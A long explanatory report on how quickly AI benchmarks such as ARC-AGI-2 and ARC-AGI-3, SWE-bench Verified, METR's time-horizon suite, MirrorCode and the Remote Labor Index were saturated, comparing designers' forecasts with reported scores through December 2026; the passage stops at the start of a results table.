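ARC-AGI-2 kept the first edition's coloured grids and two attempts per puzzle. To make the puzzles harder for AI, the designers looked at how reasoning models failed. ARC Prize (2025) reports that models could reliably find a single rule that applies to a whole grid. They struggled when several rules affected one another, when the right rule depended on the context, or when shapes acted as symbols, such as a key in one corner showing which colour each shape should become. To make brute-force search less useful, the designers removed every evaluation puzzle that an entrant in the 2020 competition had solved.

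People found the new puzzles harder too. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time at 5 minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first edition. An earlier report by Chollet and colleagues gives 2.3 minutes, but that average covers all the puzzles they tested, including ones they later rejected.

Only two people had tested the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. They earned $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and it qualified only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

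The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, which is true because of how the benchmark was built, but the average tester scored 60%. The foundation's 85% prize threshold is well above an ordinary person's level.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each: public, semi-private and private. The foundation uses the semi-private set for commercial models and the competition's live leaderboard, and the private set for the final ranking. It matched the three sets for difficulty so that a system's expected score would be nearly the same on each.

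### What the designers expected of ARC-AGI-2

In his December 2024 post on the o3 preview, before ARC-AGI-2 was finished, Chollet wrote that early data suggested o3 might score below 30% on it even with a great deal of computing, while a smart person would still score above 95% without training. By launch, the foundation's estimates were lower. Based on old puzzles it had carried over into the new test, it estimated that the preview would score about 4% with less computing and at most 15% to 20% with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle.

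Neither estimate is about how long the test would last, and the foundation gave no date. Chollet and colleagues wrote on the benchmark's page that "log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2". Log-linear scaling is the pattern Greenblatt had found, in which each doubling adds a similar number of points. Chollet and colleagues thought matching people's efficiency would take new methods of adapting during the test, or a new kind of AI system.

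The first results fitted these expectations. In April 2025, ARC Prize found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. These scores couldn't be used to check the estimate of 15% to 20%, which was for the preview version. As of May, no leading model had scored above 5%.

### From 3% to 85% in under a year

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
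| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 85% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 competition | 91% |

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, won with a small model of 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles, and it kept adapting to each test puzzle. The winning entry cost 20 cents per puzzle and used largely the same method as the 2024 winner.

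Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. The company Poetiq wrote software that has a model propose a solution, check it and revise it in a loop. According to ARC Prize (2025), this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported a score of 45.1% for Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 84.6% a few months later. With 120 puzzles, the standard error of that second score is about 3 points, so it was effectively at the prize threshold. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder described both earlier editions as effectively saturated.

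By December 2025 the foundation had changed its view of what was missing, writing that engineering was the main obstacle to a high enough score, while low cost still required "science and ideas". It was proved right about the score within months, and the cost problem lasted about a year.

Competition entries still had to run offline, so they couldn't call a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results of 4 December 2026. Chen's winning entry scored 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen was the first person to win the ARC-AGI Grand Prize, which had gone unclaimed in 2024 and 2025.

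*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% on the live leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours. Several copies of an open-source language model each wrote and tested candidate programs for transforming the grids. Another component then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Much of the effort went into compressing a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the hardware. Frieder concludes that the score came from many design and training choices rather than any single component.

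This is program search built around a language model, which Chollet had recommended since before o3, so he was right again on that point. But the foundation had also said for two years that the field needed new ideas, and Frieder mostly describes known techniques, carefully combined and applied to a much better model. The claim about log-linear scaling is harder to judge, because Deep Think's jump from 45% to 85% could have come from more compute, better training or a new method, and the scores alone don't show which.

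### Practising on look-alike puzzles

Some of the rise may reflect practice on this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could give a model that practice. The model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. A private puzzle will then probably resemble one the model has practised, even though nobody leaked it.

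The foundation believes that this happened to both editions, whether or not companies intended it, but doesn't know how much it raised scores. The foundation made the problem worse by calibrating the public and private sets to match. This made scores comparable, but it also meant that developers who practised on puzzles like the public ones were also preparing for the private ones.

Practice alone was not enough to pass 80%, though, since NVARC had trained on artificial puzzles too and reached only 24%. The systems that passed 80% also used far more capable models.

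### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that a player has to learn each game by trying things.

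ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the most common failure in 160 recorded runs was that the models detected what an action did but didn't use this to work out how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move, and had observed another key dip it in paint by its sixth. It never identified the goal of copying the picture, and it scored zero. The models also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger.

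The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, with ten people per game, and considered only games that at least two people could finish the first time they saw them. It published 25 and kept 55 semi-private and 55 private. This time it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practising on the public games would help less.

### Scoring by number of actions

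A player scores well by finishing levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, its score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a small bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, not 50%. The foundation stops a run once it has used five times the baseline on a level, by which point finishing would earn only 4%.

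Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%, for the game.

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Most individuals score below 100%, because people who gave up are not in the baseline and slower players lose points, although ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans score 100%". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. As with ARC-AGI-2, a model can score well above an ordinary person and still be far from 100%.

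### Five months from below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't say how long the designers expected the test to last. In December 2025 they had thought the new format would require new ideas, and in July 2026 ARC Prize still described the games as hard for current AI.

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the ARC Prize foundation expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need many more actions than a person. It disclosed this only in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also shows that the expectation was wrong. In its run at maximum effort with the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

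The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the foundation's own, and the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a developer built for its model.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
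| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

People still cost much less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Why memory makes so much difference

In the standard harness, the model receives the grid, reasons privately and replies with a move. The harness keeps the reply but discards the reasoning. On the next turn, the model can see its move and any notes it included in its reply, but not the plan behind the move, so it has to interpret the game again almost from scratch.

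It then starts to lose the moves as well, because the harness deletes the oldest part of the history once the total exceeds 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history holds at most about 42 grids. Many games take longer than that. In one, Opus 4.7 was still discovering a new rule on move 227.

Forgetting lowers scores especially sharply under this system. A player who forgets what a key does has to test it again, and each test counts as an action. Taking twice as many actions cuts the score for a level to a quarter. The later levels combine everything the player has learned so far, and they carry the most weight.

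OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation's results for Astra at different levels of effort support the same conclusion. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels, including one with no private reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, probably because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. At maximum effort, Astra reached 62.7%, helped by a shorthand it devised for recording rules and plans.

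Researchers who built their own harnesses also concentrated on memory. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize for papers in the 2026 competition, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, though they reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result.

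Memory explained only part of the models' failures. Even with its reasoning intact, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, on games easier than those on which Astra scored almost perfectly. ARC Prize's diagnosis in May, that models failed to build a picture of how a game works, was therefore partly right, but its own harness had caused some of the confusion it attributed to the models.

### Should the harness be neutral?

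The foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses, because it wants to measure how an AI handles a game that nobody has prepared it for, and a programmer who knows the games can put much of the solution into the software. The resulting scores can be misleading. In early tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on a different game with or without the harness. The foundation also wanted every company's model to face the same conditions, and it argued that a future AGI should not need special help with a new task.

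OpenAI replied that the standard harness switched off two settings its models normally use. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a long task, as they do in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Neither setting contains any information about the games. In OpenAI's view, a test that switches them off measures the effect of the settings as well as the model.

OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but its argument is sound. The Duke result shows that software built around particular games may not work on others, which isn't evidence against general-purpose memory. The human testers had such memory too. They had no notepad or code, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person whose thoughts were erased after every move would surely have needed many more actions.

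The foundation accepted much of this in September, when it began publishing both scores. It had correctly predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside companies' own products.

### Which score answers which question

The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether AI can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people, because Astra achieved it with features that any developer can switch on. By that score, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated on 3 September 2026.

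The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, or a new model with an old one. It also measures the narrower skill of deciding what to write down when everything else will be lost. In December, standard scores still had room to rise. With only 55 games, the 11-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to chance, but the 20-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon probably is not.

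Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in less than two months.

Neither score settles whether Astra is an AGI. OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had begun. The foundation answered that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work outside games lacks.

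Entrants in the 2026 competition faced tighter limits. The best of them, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### ARC-AGI-4 and Chollet's forecast

The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that can only be solved with a new idea. The foundation was designing this test a year after it wrote, in December 2025, that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

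Chollet has predicted that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. He has also said that people will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His forecast therefore implies that designers will keep finding such tasks for several more editions of the benchmark. The foundation's post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, called the model "a noticeable step-function change" but gave no new date for AGI.

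If the foundation continues to release one edition a year, ARC-AGI-6 will appear in early 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in early 2030, which roughly fits Chollet's predicted date. But the time each edition lasts has fallen from five years to one year and then to just over five months. Chollet and his colleagues have also repeatedly overestimated how long the missing abilities would take to arrive. Both are reasons to think AI will meet his definition sooner than he predicted.

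ARC-AGI-4 may complicate that definition. Ordinary people can finish the games in ARC-AGI-3 within minutes, but few regularly come up with ideas that nobody has had before. If the new tasks are also hard for most people, an AI could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still be an AGI in Chollet's sense.

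## Software engineering tests: SWE-bench, METR's task suite and MirrorCode

Many software projects keep public records of each reported bug, the change that fixed it and the tests that confirm the fix. These records provide a large supply of ready-made tasks, whereas the designers of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI had to invent all of theirs. In October 2023, a month before GPQA came out, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such records into a benchmark.

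### From a bug report to a test

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each change, and required at least one test to fail without it and pass with it. That left 2,294 tasks.

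The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. The programmers' fixes changed 33 lines on average, so finding the right place to edit is much of the difficulty.

One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx ignored a formatting setting in sections headed "Other Parameters". A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function, but wrote the new code as if the setting were always on. The code failed one of the project's tests, which switches the setting off.

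The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, partly because its harness was limited. Most of the codebases were too big for a model to read, so the harness used a keyword search to choose which files to show it. In one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. The model then had to write its fix in one attempt, without running any code. Better searching alone would not have helped much, since Claude 2 solved only 4.8% when it was shown the right files. Jimenez and colleagues described their methods as the simplest possible baselines and encouraged others to try agents, which can search the code and test their fixes over many steps.

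### What the designers expected

Jimenez and colleagues did not predict when models would saturate SWE-bench. They thought its difficulty made it "useful for gauging LM progress in the long term". They worried less about saturation than about the difficulty putting people off, so they also released Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks.

The SWE-bench paper also called software engineering a "sustainable" source of tests. Collecting tasks took little human work, so the benchmark could be updated with issues newer than a model's training data, which would prevent contamination. The plan was sound, but companies came to report scores on a fixed set of old issues.

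### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company needed a reliable measure of whether models could complete software tasks unaided, because its safety policy treated that ability as a key sign of risk. Some of the original tasks were impossible, which made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one, and kept 500.

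Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the best score as 74.9% in about August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 5 points between two scores in this range. The 6-point gain over half a year was therefore only just detectable.

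To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One set of tests, for a code-checking tool, looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned.
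- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. One programmer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 7 had a mixture of problems.

If no model could pass any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. But some models passed tasks of this kind because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required an option called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding an option by that name in about version 4.1.

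OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing how models did on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But the tasks and their solutions stayed public, and later models were trained on them.

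On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified because of the faulty tests and leaked solutions, and it advised other companies to stop too. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

Verified had lasted 18 months, and SWE-bench as a whole had lasted 28. Both periods are short for something described as "long term", though the phrase is vague. The designers correctly expected that a fixed set of public issues would need refreshing, but they didn't foresee how soon it would be needed.

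### Starting below zero

Ofir Press, one of the designers of SWE-bench, later proposed that a new benchmark should start at "-200%", meaning that its tasks should be so hard that a model three times better than the current best would still score zero. SWE-bench did not meet this standard, since Claude 2 already solved a few of its tasks at launch.

A reserve of tasks too hard for current models delays saturation, but while those tasks remain unsolved, they can't be used to rank models or measure their progress. Designers also can't use models' successes to check that the tasks are sound, and FrontierMath showed how easily a faulty problem can be mistaken for a hard one.

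The rule also needs a way to measure "three times better". Percentage scores don't provide one, because going from 2% to 6% on one test may take far less progress than going from 30% to 90% on another. METR had already proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a person, which is a more natural unit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

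METR then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures.

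GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they can do.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails for short tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rises steadily only beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are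 tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress on long tasks more impressive than earlier progress on short ones.

### When too few tasks remain unsolved

To find the point where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it solves. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. It released an expanded suite at the end of January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called that suite "nearly saturated".

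Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper bound is much further from the estimate than the lower bound because the short tasks provide plenty of evidence that the horizon isn't very short, but there are very few long tasks to show that it isn't very long.

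Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of horizons at around 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of AI progress at the 2025 rate. David Rein, who had moved from GPQA to METR, wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

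The noise comes from having so few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At 15%, its horizon is probably well below 16 hours, and at 95% it is far above. If the model solves all five, the results set hardly any upper limit on its horizon, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

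Even the total of 228 tasks overstates the amount of independent evidence. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups the tasks into about 80 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. The longest tasks are also the most likely to have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound was lower than Opus 4.6's, although Mythos Preview appeared to be more capable, so neither upper bound can have been very informative. On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

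The suite reached its limit sooner than even the recent trend implied. If the best models' time horizon had kept doubling every 135 days from GPT-5's level, it would have reached 16 hours in late August 2026. At the historical rate, it would have done so in March 2027.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative, and she doubted that METR could build similar software tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year.

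### Showing what a model cannot do

Losing the upper bound on a model's abilities matters most for safety. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do dangerous things, such as carrying out a long cyberattack or an AI research project by itself. A test can support this claim if the model fails relevant tasks in it. For example, a model that fails nearly every task that takes a person more than a day is unlikely to manage a month-long project. Once a model solves nearly everything in the test, the result gives only a lower bound on what it can do.

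Anthropic had this problem with Opus 4.6, which did so well on the company's tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said it couldn't. They may well have been right, but outsiders have good reason to want better evidence than the opinions of a developer's employees.

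Longer tasks would restore the upper bound for a while, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. At the nearly $100 an hour that GPQA's designers paid, this would cost around $320,000, more than twice GPQA's whole budget. That estimate excludes the cost of writing the tasks and of paying people who give up halfway.

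Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski answered this kind of pessimism on Epoch AI's podcast. Burnham argued that if someone wants a task done and can't get an AI system to do it after half a day of trying, a benchmark can be built from that task. He advised designers to try a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on a full test. Adamczewski expected good tests to become more valuable as well as more costly, because knowing what AI can't do matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

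They are right that harder tests remain possible and may be worth the money. But a company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a new test, and half a day of failed attempts is weak evidence about what a determined user could get the model to do. The argument about upper bounds is about how quickly designers can make harder tests, and neither reply shows that they can keep up with the models.

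METR has since lengthened its suite. The update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour working week, models had already reached the top of the range that Cotra considered likely for the end of the year.

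This also gives a rough idea of how long scores would take to start rising on a benchmark built to Press's rule. If "three times better" means a time horizon three times as long, models need about 1.6 doublings. That would have taken 11 months at the historical rate, but takes less than six at the current one.

The update found clearer limits on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a person has to judge the designs, which is slower than running a program and leaves more room for disagreement. Nobody knows how long these limits will last.

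METR also increasingly relies on evidence from outside its task suite. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

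For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access to internal information. Such access may be a better way to find out what a model can do than any fixed test, but the findings are less convincing to others because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a model fails a published benchmark, other researchers can repeat the test.

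### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program from the outside

Epoch AI and METR designed MirrorCode to test software skills on much longer projects, and they could make the tasks harder by choosing bigger programs. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results in April 2026, and the full benchmark followed in June.

In MirrorCode, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. Epoch AI gives it the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input. The model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch hides 34% of the tests on average, so that the model can't pass by storing the right answers.

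This design avoids the main fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. If the documentation leaves out a detail, the model can discover it by running the original program, whereas a model working on a SWE-bench issue could not find out a function name that the tests required.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* carries a risk of contamination, because its programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI reports that models rebuilt several programs they showed no detailed memory of, and failed on others they did seem to remember. Memory therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped with some.

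Adamczewski had meant MirrorCode to be very hard. On the podcast, recorded before the release, he said that models had already saturated many of the tasks he created early in the project. He concluded that designers can underestimate AI progress even when they think they have allowed for it. The largest task that models had definitely completed at that point was to rebuild a program that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do the same without AI.

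The best models had failed to rebuild Pkl, an Apple programming language with roughly 100,000 lines of code, even using up to about a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that a bigger token budget would be enough, but he was very unsure.

In the results published at the release, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch and METR estimate that a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. (The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Under MirrorCode's own rule that is a failure, but Epoch reasonably treats the program as rebuilt, since the missing case concerned a rarely used command.)

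Two weeks is about 80 working hours, which is more than the 66-hour upper bound that METR had given Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. Part of the gap may come from Opus 4.7 being a newer model and the human time being an estimate. But Cotra had also noticed that agents were completing some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that were far longer than their measured horizons suggested they could handle. In MirrorCode, a model can compare its work with the original at every step to find what remains to be done, which most software projects don't allow. MirrorCode therefore shows how large a project AI can finish when the goal is completely clear, and a model that finishes such a project could still do badly on a vaguer one of the same length.

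Opus 4.7 had the highest score when MirrorCode launched, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Import AI (2026) quotes the designers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

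Epoch has since made its public leaderboard harder by leaving out the smallest programs, and it now allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. Scores under these rules can't be compared directly with the 56% at launch. Epoch describes the benchmark as "not fully solved" and could extend it with much larger programs. Adamczewski mentioned the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

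## Tests that lasted longer, or fell about when their designers expected

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on projects such as animations and floor plans. Programs can check code or a numerical answer, but they can't reliably tell whether a client would accept this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the RLI in October 2025, when the best AI system completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. In November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

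### Freelance projects that people judge

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers supplied most of the 550 candidate projects. The designers kept 240 and published 10. Each project includes the brief, any files the freelancer had to work from and the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

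In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The AI gets a photo and a table of measurements, and has to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The score, which the designers call the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. The designers had tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

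Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that the judging was reliable, because nearly all the AI's work failed when the benchmark launched, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the judging now that many more projects pass. The designers expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

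### What the designers expected

At launch, Manus, an AI agent from a company of the same name, did best, completing 6 of the 240 projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 2. Many submissions had basic faults, such as files that wouldn't open or a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The systems did best at audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

A gap of four projects could easily be due to chance, so the designers also had people compare the systems' work directly. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means judges should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. These ratings let the designers detect progress even while the systems failed almost every project.

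Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally had higher ratings, and the Center for AI Safety wrote of "signs of steady improvement over time". Neither said when scores would become high. Mantas Mazeika, the lead author, told Tech Brew (*AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work*, 2025) that AI development moves fast, "so things could look very different in five years". Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told the same outlet that there was "a long way" to go. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Jones (*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025) that using AI alone would "eventually" be more efficient than combining it with human labour.

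These remarks are too vague to count as failed forecasts. Mazeika said only what could happen within five years, which is consistent with a large change in one. But a company that planned on having five years would have been badly late.

### From 6 projects to 99

| Reported | System | Score | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
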